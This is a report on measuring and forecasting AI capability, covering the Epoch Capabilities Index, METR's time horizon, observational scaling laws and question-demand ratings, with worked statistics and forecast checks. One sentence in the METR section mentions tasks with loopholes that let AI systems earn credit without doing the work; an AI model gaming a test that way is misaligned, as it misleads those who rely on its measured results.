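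Under the beta distribution, the clipping limit has a surprisingly large effect. With the same 10-point noise, raising the limit from 99.9% to 99.99% multiplies the odds favoring an expected score of 99% over one of 90% by about 145. A system's results on other benchmarks will limit how much this raises its general score, and Epoch AI includes only systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But it also keeps those systems' near-perfect scores, and the strongest systems have the most of them.

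A different link function would avoid the problem. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. On the straight line, a perfect score shows only that a system is above some minimum. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab proposes giving each benchmark a ceiling, which would allow for questions that no system can get right. Using counts of correct answers would help most, because 100 out of 100 can go into the calculation without being changed to 99.9%.

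### From index points to hours of work

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues link their scale to METR's time horizon. They randomly chose about 60% of the systems that METR had measured and fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. They used the other 40% to check it. The result is

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

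For GPT-5, at 2.65, this gives a time horizon of about three hours. The time horizon doubles every 0.19 units, which is consistent with Epoch AI's rule of about five index points per doubling.

The line fitted to the index accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Ho and colleagues replaced the index with single benchmarks, GPQA Diamond accounted for 75%, and the median over 18 benchmarks was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten systems. Two benchmarks predicted the time horizon worse than guessing the average. One of them was SWE-bench Verified, which is odd because METR's tasks are mostly about software. Combining many benchmarks seems to improve the prediction.

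A random split puts weak and strong systems in both groups, so the check only tests whether the line works between known points. A test of extrapolation would fit the line to the weaker systems and use it to predict the time horizons of the stronger ones. A shared upward trend also raises R², just as it raises the correlations between benchmarks.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons mapped from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google have reported for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the mapped values were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are a strong reason for caution about treating a mapped time horizon as a forecast of real work. They don't show that the mapping fails to predict results on METR's tasks, which is its purpose. The gap could arise because everyday research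 is messier than a benchmark, because the line was extrapolated too far, or both.

### The forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the record capability score rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67, based on systems that set a new record when they were released. They extended this trend by three years and predicted a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. Using the mapping, they converted this to a predicted time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

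The upper end of the slope's interval is only one and a half times its lower end, a difference of 0.22 units a year. Over three years, that difference adds up to 0.66 units. The mapping multiplies this by 3.69, which gives 2.4, and then takes the exponential, which gives a range of about 11-fold. The same uncertainty in the slope would give a range of just over twofold after one year and 58-fold after five.

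The endpoints of the published interval can be reproduced by starting from GPT-5's 2.65:

| Slope (units a year) | Capability in October 2028 | Time horizon in weeks of 168 hours | Time horizon in working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 0.55 | 4.30 | 8 | 33 |
| 0.67 | 4.66 | 30 | 126 |

The middle row differs from the published 17 weeks because of rounding. A capability of 4.4 would give 11 weeks and 4.5 would give 17, so a small rounding difference in capability makes a large difference in weeks.

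The published weeks are also calendar weeks of 168 hours, but the time horizon measures human working time, and a person works about 40 hours a week. The published 17 weeks therefore equal about 71 working weeks, roughly four times as long as a four-month project. In working weeks, the interval runs from 11 weeks to more than two years.

Even so, the interval is too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty in the slope of the trend. The slope of the mapping, 3.69, is also an estimate, based on a couple of dozen systems. Changing it by 10% while holding the line fixed at a capability of 2 changes the time horizon at a capability of 4.3 by a factor of 2.3. The choice of starting year matters even more. Including the sparse data from before 2023 slows the trend to 0.42 units a year and lowers the forecast for 2028 to 3.8 units. The same mapping then gives a time horizon of a little over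 one calendar week, which is about a thirteenth of the published figure and well below the bottom of the interval.

The forecast also assumes that the causes of past progress will continue. Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of computing power and better methods. Within three families of Llama systems, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, a tenfold increase in training computation added about 0.4 units. After allowing for this, they estimated that the record would rise by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5) with no growth in computing power. At 0.3 a year, the capability forecast for 2028 falls from 4.30 to 3.55, and the mapped time horizon is 16 times shorter. Progress might slow even more if computing power actually stopped growing, because research also uses a lot of it. AI systems that speed up AI research would have the opposite effect.

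### How the trend has held up

Ho and colleagues tested the method by asking what it would have predicted at the start of September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as a hard case. The straight line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every system that set a record after that date was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and the first of these came out that month. This is only one test, and it covers only one year, while the main forecast covers three, but it shows that a new training method can quickly make a well-fitting line inaccurate.

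Epoch AI now puts the trend since the first reasoning models at 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for systems without reasoning. Ho and colleagues' 0.55 units a year comes to 13 or 16 points, depending on the conversion. The systems below can be compared with a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises by 14 points a year:

| System | Release | Index score | Line from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
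| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 154 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 (earlier 166) | About 165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 168 |

The line stayed accurate for a year. Astra's earlier score was almost exactly on it. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the current record, is about six points above the line, the equivalent of five months of progress. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the record rose by about 19 points a year, which is near the top of Ho and colleagues' interval if one of their units equals 29 points, and above it if a unit equals 24.

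Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2 is a single data point. Its score also calls for caution because a record-holder is by definition the system with the highest estimate, so it is more likely than other systems to have benefited from luck. And few benchmarks can still lower a score of 174.

The lead also passes from one company to another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in November 2026 that OpenAI's systems had made up most of the frontier after the pace changed in 2024, and that Anthropic's had since taken over after speeding up about a year later. If that is right, the steady line since 2024 combines two companies' separate trends. A forecaster who extends it assumes that another company will take over when the current leader slows down.

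## From a general score to a particular task: forecasts and their results

Predictions of a system's score on a single benchmark from the Epoch Capabilities Index are typically off by about 10 percentage points. This error hardly matters on a chart of progress over several years, but it matters more to a company choosing a system to write its software, or to an agency that wants to know when AI systems will be able to break into a well-defended network.

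An average is easier to predict than the individual task scores that go into it. If a forecaster misses each of 20 task scores by about 15 points and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, leaving the forecast of the average off by about 3 points. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* looked at 36 model sizes and found that overall benchmark performance was moderately predictable from the computing power used in training. Success at predicting an average is weak evidence that the same method will work for one task.

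### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Researchers usually find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive and often yields only three to five points. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 models from 21 families that other people had already published.

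They first used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores on standard benchmarks to three numbers. The first, S₁, is a weighted average of all the benchmark scores and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in them. S₂ emphasizes mathematics and programming, and S₃ mostly programming. Together the three account for about 97%.

They then found that, within a model family, S₁ rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Each family has its own line, because some training recipes get more capability out of the same computation.

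The last step connects the three numbers to the task of interest:

expected score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

This is the logistic curve from IRT, with a weighted sum in place of a single capability. Fitting the curve to the results of models that have already attempted the task gives the weights w and the constant b. The formula doesn't include training compute, so the method also works for systems such as GPT-4, whose developer kept its training compute secret.

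The method therefore predicts how an existing model will do on a test it has not yet taken. To predict the results of a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would also have to guess its S₁, S₂ and S₃. This makes the study a fairly clean test of mapping extrapolation, because it involves no trend over time.

### How far the predictions reached

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the performance of the other 30. The largest of those, Llama 3 70B, was trained with 75 times as much computation as the cutoff.

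This extrapolation is smaller than it sounds. Ho and colleagues found that Llama models gained 0.4 units per tenfold increase. At that rate, a factor of 75 adds about 0.75 units, or less than a year and a half of progress at the pace they measured.

The targets included four tasks known for "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Plotting dozens of models instead of a handful showed a steep but smooth curve rather than a sudden jump. Results from models that did only slightly better than guessing were often enough to predict where the rise would occur. Predictions based on computation alone were much less accurate.

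Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used more than 400 times as much computation as the cutoff. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well, but those for school arithmetic problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off.

There is less evidence on agents, which are systems that carry out a task in many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of systems on two collections of agent tasks, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, even though these systems scored more than 10 points above the ones used for fitting, but this is based on only three results from two systems. When the researchers held out a fifth of the systems on one of the collections, the curve predicted scores that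 were somewhat too low.

The curve for writing words in the phonetic alphabet did not match the stronger models' results. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of their benchmarks covered the skill, a gap that no choice of weights could fix.

They also varied the number of components and found that three gave the most reliable predictions overall, and two or three worked best for agents. So the general score alone was not the best predictor, even though the study is often taken as support for a single general score.

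### Two models with the same average

Two of the models whose benchmark scores Ruan and colleagues collected show why. Llama 30B is a general language model from Meta, and CodeLlama 34B is a Llama 2 model that Meta trained further on code.

| Benchmark | Llama 30B | CodeLlama 34B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| ARC-C (school science) | 61.4% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 84.7% | 75.8% |
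| Winogrande (commonsense) | 80.0% | 73.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.3% | 39.1% |
| XWinograd (several languages) | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7% | 47.6% |
| Average | 60.7% | 60.5% |

The models are level on average, but one scores more than twice as high as the other on programming. The difference is too large to be luck, because the models solved 34 and 78 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

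If the two models took a new programming test and again scored about 21% and 48%, any curve based on the average would predict nearly the same score for both, and so would miss at least one of them by 13 points or more. Leaving programming out of the average makes the forecast worse, because Llama 30B then leads by 67.3% to 62.7% and a forecaster would wrongly expect it to score higher on the new test.

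A second score, for programming ability, distinguishes the two. It has to come from a different programming test than the one being predicted, or the prediction would be circular.

### Forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) attempted the full forecast, including predictions of future scores. They compared six methods for predicting how agents would score on benchmarks. The direct methods predict a model's benchmark score from its release date or training computation. The two-step methods first predict a general score, such as the first principal component or an Elo rating based on people's votes, and then convert it into a benchmark score. The general score is useful as an intermediate step because far more systems have one than have a result on an expensive agent benchmark.

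In their two-step forecast, they predicted that agents with no special preparation would score 55% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in early 2026. They predicted 85% for agents with high elicitation, meaning a lot of effort to get the best out of the underlying model.

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The high forecast of 85% was about four points too high. The 80.9% score is little help in judging the low forecast, which would need to be compared with a score from a similarly plain agent.

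An error of four points is a good result, but OpenAI's o3 had already scored 71.7% before the forecast came out, so predicting no change would have missed by only nine points. An accurate final number also doesn't show that both steps were right. If the general score rose faster than predicted and the benchmark score responded less to it than predicted, the two errors would partly cancel.

Other forecasters overshot by more. The median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI reports was 88%. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the best actual score at that point was 74.5%. These forecasts were made in different ways and were all too high, so the cause may lie in the benchmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes developers moving to a harder test as their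 systems approached the older one's ceiling. If faulty problems put that ceiling below 100%, a logistic curve that rises to 100% will predict scores that are too high near the top.

In the same survey, the median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. On Cybench, a set of tasks from cybersecurity competitions, scores rose faster than the forecasters' combined prediction, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Assuming faster general progress would have improved the Cybench forecast but made the SWE-bench Verified forecast even less accurate, so adjusting a single general score could not have corrected both.

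Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts differ by 30 points, which is much more than the error in the higher one. The difference comes from how people set up the agent, which a general score for the underlying model leaves out.

### Rating the questions

All of these methods predict a system's overall score on a benchmark, but someone about to give a system a particular job wants to know whether it will succeed at that job. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) approaches this by rating what each question demands before any system attempts it.

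They rate each question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover kinds of thinking, such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

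GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average rank correlation 0.86).

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions and calculated each model's ability on every scale. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, based on questions on which no other demand is higher. The 18 abilities form the model's profile, which shows weaknesses that a single average would miss. For example, if a question demands level 4 in logic and a model's logical ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however good it is at everything else.

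Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Testing another model wouldn't change the ability either, though it could change a score on the Epoch index.

Some models get abilities above 5, although the ratings stop at 5+ and few questions reach that level. These values come from the fitted curve, so they are scale extrapolations. To constrain the curve, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20, which carries half the total weight in the fit. An ability of 5.5 therefore depends partly on that choice.

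### Predicting success question by question

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, on each model's results. It estimated the model's chance of success on a question from the question's ratings alone. They compared it with a random forest that received a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model trained to predict success from the full text.

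The table shows the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions used for the test | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
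| From tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings only match the trained Llama model, but that model took 300 hours of computing per system, while the random forest took four seconds once the ratings existed. The ratings have the advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the summary of words does slightly worse than guessing. The chances predicted from the ratings were also more realistic, off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the Llama model.

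A plain average score gets exactly 0.5 here because it assigns every question the same chance of success, which makes it a weak baseline. A single difficulty rating for each question would be a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set, so a useful profile can be quite short.

The drop among the strongest systems is the most worrying result for a forecaster. On new benchmarks, the figure for GPT-4o fell from 0.88 to 0.83, while that for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to a shortage of questions hard enough for such systems. Systems have improved much since o1, so the shortage must now be worse.

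The two methods also cover different situations. The curves of Ruan and colleagues predict how a new system will perform on a task that weaker systems have already attempted, while the demand ratings predict how a tested system will perform on a new task. A forecast about AI doing some novel kind of work in 2030 involves both a new system and a new task, and neither study tested that combination.

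### Equal accuracy, different ability

So far this report has used "general score" to mean either an average or an ability estimate, without distinguishing between them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that the two express different theories of capability, and that people who publish test results seldom state which theory they hold.

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Capability is then average accuracy, and every question counts equally. In item response theory, questions with steeper slopes count for more.

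The theories can give different results even on a test of four questions. In this example, all four have difficulty 0, but two have a slope of 2 and the other two have a slope of 0.5. System A answers only the two steep questions correctly, and system B only the two shallow ones. Both are 50% accurate, so they get the same score under classical test theory.

Under IRT, the best-fitting capability depends on the sum of the slopes of the correctly answered questions. That sum is 4 for A and 1 for B, which gives capabilities of 0.86 and −0.86. On a new question with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the model predicts that A will succeed 70% of the time and B 30%.

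If all four slopes were equal, both systems would get the same ability, whichever two questions each had answered correctly. An analyst estimates the slopes from the results of other systems. A question gets a shallow slope when success on it is only loosely related to success on the rest of the test. The question may be badly written, or it may depend on a separate skill. In the second case, the IRT score gives less weight to the skill that makes B useful to somebody.

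Jo and Wilson compared the theories on seven small open models and eight tasks. The rankings mostly agreed. But one Qwen model that was equally accurate on two tasks got a lower ability estimate on the one about sarcasm, because the sarcasm questions were easier.

They don't think any theory is best in general. For forecasting, at least, a practical way to choose is to hide some results and see which score predicts them better.

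Profiles have a similar problem, because the estimate for one skill can depend on which other skills are listed. Jo and Wilson estimated separate skills for each model. In one version, only a low estimate of social reasoning could account for bad movie recommendations. When they added world knowledge to the list, the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly, although the models' answers had not changed. Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales are also a chosen list, so their profiles may depend on that choice too.

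### When one number is enough

A single number works well for comparing systems of the same kind that are far apart in capability. Llama 2 70B averages 66.5% on the seven benchmarks in the table of two models above, and Llama 2 7B averages 53.7%. The larger model scores higher on all seven, so choosing between them doesn't require a profile of separate scores.

When two systems are of different kinds, the one with a much higher general score can still do worse on a particular task. CodeLlama 7B averages 48.6%, 18 points below Llama 2 70B, yet it scores 33.5% on HumanEval against the larger model's 29.9%. This is an extreme case, since Meta built CodeLlama for programming. The leading general systems of 2026 differ much less in their mix of skills, but their general scores are also close together, so results for the kind of work in question are a better guide for a buyer choosing among them.

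A single number is often good enough for dating progress on an ordinary benchmark. For the two Epoch index benchmarks with slopes of 0.21 and 0.08, a forecast error of 10 percentage points near the middle of the range corresponds to about 2 and 5 index points, respectively. At 14 index points a year, that error shifts the predicted date by roughly two to four months. The same error near the ceiling would shift it by much more.

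The typical forecast error, however, was calculated from benchmarks that test skills which have improved along with everything else. If a job depends on something current systems can hardly do, such as remembering what they learned last month, the general score can rise for years without systems becoming able to do the job. A forecaster then needs a separate estimate for that skill, which will usually be rough because there are few results to base it on.

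## METR's time horizon: capability expressed in human working time

METR's time horizon expresses AI capability in human working time, a unit that everyone knows, whereas a score of 150 on the Epoch index means nothing to someone who doesn't know the index. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear. They defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

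The idea of tying an ability score to an outside unit predates METR's time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call it "capability anchoring" and cite the Lexile Framework as an earlier example from reading measurement. They also describe a trade-off in which a time horizon requires tasks with a known human completion time, while the Epoch index can combine dozens of benchmarks because it has no outside unit.

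### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's tasks are mostly software work, such as writing a function or training a program to sort inputs into categories. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. METR recruits software engineers and times their attempts, typically about four per task, then takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, which is twice the first and half the second.

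Some tasks have no valid human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29% of the 228 they reanalysed.

The AI system gets the same instructions and makes several attempts at each task without help. METR ignores how long the system takes, so a time horizon of one hour doesn't mean that the system works for an hour.

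According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the original paper, AI agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with any single step. Task length would then be a natural measure of difficulty, and the time a task takes humans did strongly predict whether agents succeeded. The systems of early 2025 almost never failed the shortest tasks.

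METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's time horizon and β (beta) is the slope. This is the basic IRT formula with log₂ h as the capability and log₂ t as the difficulty, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. METR bases each task's difficulty on human working time, so it has only h and β to estimate for each system. The Epoch index instead estimates difficulties from the AI systems' results.

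Suppose each doubling of the time a task takes humans halves a system's odds of success. If the system's 50% time horizon is one hour, it has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, a 20% chance on a four-hour task and an 11% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, which is the more useful figure for a customer who needs reliable work, is therefore only 15 minutes.

Among tasks of a given length, a system tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others. A 50% chance of success therefore doesn't mean an even chance on each task, and trying again helps less than the percentage suggests. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, METR's formula would imply that about 60% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were.

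Many tasks are variations on one another, and METR groups these into families. In the fit, each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

### How new tasks changed the results

METR has used tasks from three collections. SWAA contains very short tasks, HCAST contains longer software tasks, and RE-Bench contains open-ended machine learning problems. The first version of the measure, from March 2025, used 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a system earn credit without doing the work.

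The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. The most capable systems are therefore measured mainly on tasks whose length is an estimate.

The new tasks changed the time horizons of individual systems, in some cases by more than half:

| System | Time horizon, original version (minutes) | Time horizon, version 1.1 (minutes) |
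|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes in the original version and from 170 to 729 minutes in version 1.1. The additional long tasks narrowed the interval, but its upper bound is still more than four times its lower bound.

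Estimated time horizons fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the longest time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the original tasks and every 131 days on the new ones, which is about 26% more doublings a year. Since 2024, it had doubled every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on the new ones. Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but both calculations use the old estimates for the earliest systems. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The trend's sensitivity to the mix of tasks matters in the dispute over whether progress sped up in 2024.

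METR also switched to different testing software at the same time. It ran five systems on the old tasks using both the old and new software. With the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in average success, and both did better with the old software. METR attributes most of the changes between versions to the tasks and to chance.

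METR may also skip some model releases or measure them late because it has limited capacity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

By early 2026 the tests were close to saturation. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the estimates of how long they take humans are often guesses. If a system completes most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than those tasks, and estimating it requires extending the fitted curve beyond them, which is scale extrapolation.

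### The November 2026 update

METR published its next version on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from testing public systems on abilities relevant to AI research and development. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Separate appendices cover estimating task difficulty and timing people, diagnostics for the time horizon, and a model called MCI.

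Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) says that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

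These figures fit the earlier ones. An increase from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to a 40-hour week in September 2026 is a little under three doublings in about ten months, or one every 3.4 months. But the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, and "about a working week" is imprecise. Both news reports also say the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's figure for that plot was seven months. Four months is close to the rate since 2023 in version 1.1.

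In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached roughly 40 hours. The change of tasks makes the comparison imperfect, but the forecast was clearly too low.

Strong systems remain difficult to measure even with longer tasks. Having several engineers each spend a week or more on a task is expensive, and some engineers will fail, so more of the human times are likely to be estimates rather than measurements. Tasks of that length are also less likely to have results that a program can check.

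Two of the new tests deal with this second problem by using human judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In the other, AI systems scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America relays MIT Technology Review's explanation that developers have improved their systems at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. If so, a time horizon from automatically scored tasks measures the kind of work on which AI systems have improved most.

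### Converting human time into difficulty

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of version 1.1.

They replaced the straight line with a spline, which is a smooth curve made of several joined pieces. Their spline can bend but never slopes downward, so a longer task is never easier on average. In the notation of the basic IRT model, their fuller version is

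P(success) = σ(β(C − D)), where D = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The spline f converts human time into difficulty for AI. The other two terms allow tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family to be harder or easier as a group. The time horizon is the human time t at which f(log₂ t) equals the system's capability C. Because repeated attempts at a task nearly all have the same result, the model gives ten attempts at one task much less weight than single attempts at ten tasks.

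The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, 30-minute tasks in METR's collection are hardly any harder for AI systems than 2-minute ones.

When success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer, the time horizon is very sensitive to small changes in those rates. Suppose a system succeeds at 52% of 3-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. A system that does two percentage points worse at both lengths has a time horizon of 3 minutes, and one that does two points better has a time horizon of 30 minutes. A four-point difference in success rate therefore produces a tenfold difference in time horizon.

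The time horizon of the later version of GPT-4 in the table above fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR changed the tasks. Both values lie in the flat stretch, so this 57% drop reflects only a small difference in difficulty.

### Scoring the curves on tasks left out

A flexible curve usually fits known results better than a straight line, even when its extra bends fit only noise. Nguyen and Fithian therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families into five groups, fitted each curve to four of them, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been tested. They kept each family in a single group so that no curve was fitted to one variation of a task and tested on another.

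They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score and the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 0.09 if the system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the system fails, a 70% forecast gets a penalty of 1.2 and a 99% forecast gets 4.6.

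The remaining scores apply to the time horizon itself. For the 50% time horizon, the penalty is 0.5 points for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and for each success on a longer one. For the 80% time horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure on a shorter task and only 0.2 for a success on a longer one, because a system should rarely fail at tasks below that length.

Three ways of weighting tasks and families brought the number of comparisons to 12. Nguyen and Fithian's simple model with the spline and their fuller one with family and task effects both scored better than the straight line on all 12. The comparisons share the same data, so these results are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be.

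Nguyen and Fithian's straight-line baseline was already better than METR's usual model. METR's model gives each system its own slope, so one system can have a longer 50% time horizon than another but a shorter 80% one. A METR research note had found that a single slope for all systems predicts better, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

Much of the spline's advantage came from six systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period. Some of their corrected time horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The curved and straight models nearly coincide for the strongest systems in the data, so the correction changes the record of past progress more than it changes the estimates for the newest systems.

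### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a time horizon to have construct validity. They assume three of them: that the tasks represent real work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time has a consistent meaning and is measured accurately. They test the other two, which they call predictiveness and comparability.

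Predictiveness means that the time humans need for a task is a good guide to whether AI systems will fail it. If one system has a time horizon of 4 minutes and another 15 minutes, the second should do clearly better on tasks of both lengths. If it does only slightly better, the nearly fourfold gap in time horizons overstates the difference between the systems.

To check this, Nguyen and Fithian plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time and compare the curve with a reference line, on which human time would explain half the variance in difficulty. Where the curve is at least as steep as the line, human time is a useful guide to difficulty. For METR's software tasks, it is a good guide overall but a poor one between 2 and 30 minutes.

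Comparability means that multiplying the time horizon by a given factor represents the same gain anywhere on the scale. The time horizon is predictive overall but lacks comparability. Nguyen and Fithian's second plot shows each system's chance of success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together. Increasing the time horizon from 4 to 15 minutes raises the chance of success at every length by much less than other jumps do.

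The ratio of two systems' time horizons is therefore a ratio of human working times, not of abilities. If one system's time horizon is ten times another's, the tasks it completes 50% of the time take people ten times as long. How much more capable the first system is depends on where the two systems lie on the curve.

### Why the estimated abilities match METR's plot

Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system's ability C directly, without converting it into minutes. After they shifted and stretched these abilities to fit the logarithms of METR's published time horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). Their corrected time horizons match METR's less closely.

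METR's formula treats the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability, while the corrected model uses the bent curve to convert ability into minutes. A system's ability depends on its results on tasks of every length, from seconds to 30 hours, and the curve is flat over only part of that range. The straight line therefore gives nearly the right abilities, even though it converts some of them into the wrong number of minutes.

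Nguyen and Fithian say that if the curve is bent, METR's estimates shouldn't be called time horizons, though they may still be good measures of ability. In that case, METR's plot is close to an IRT ability chart with its axis labeled in minutes. This may help explain why the Epoch index, another IRT measure, correlates so well with the logarithm of METR's time horizon.

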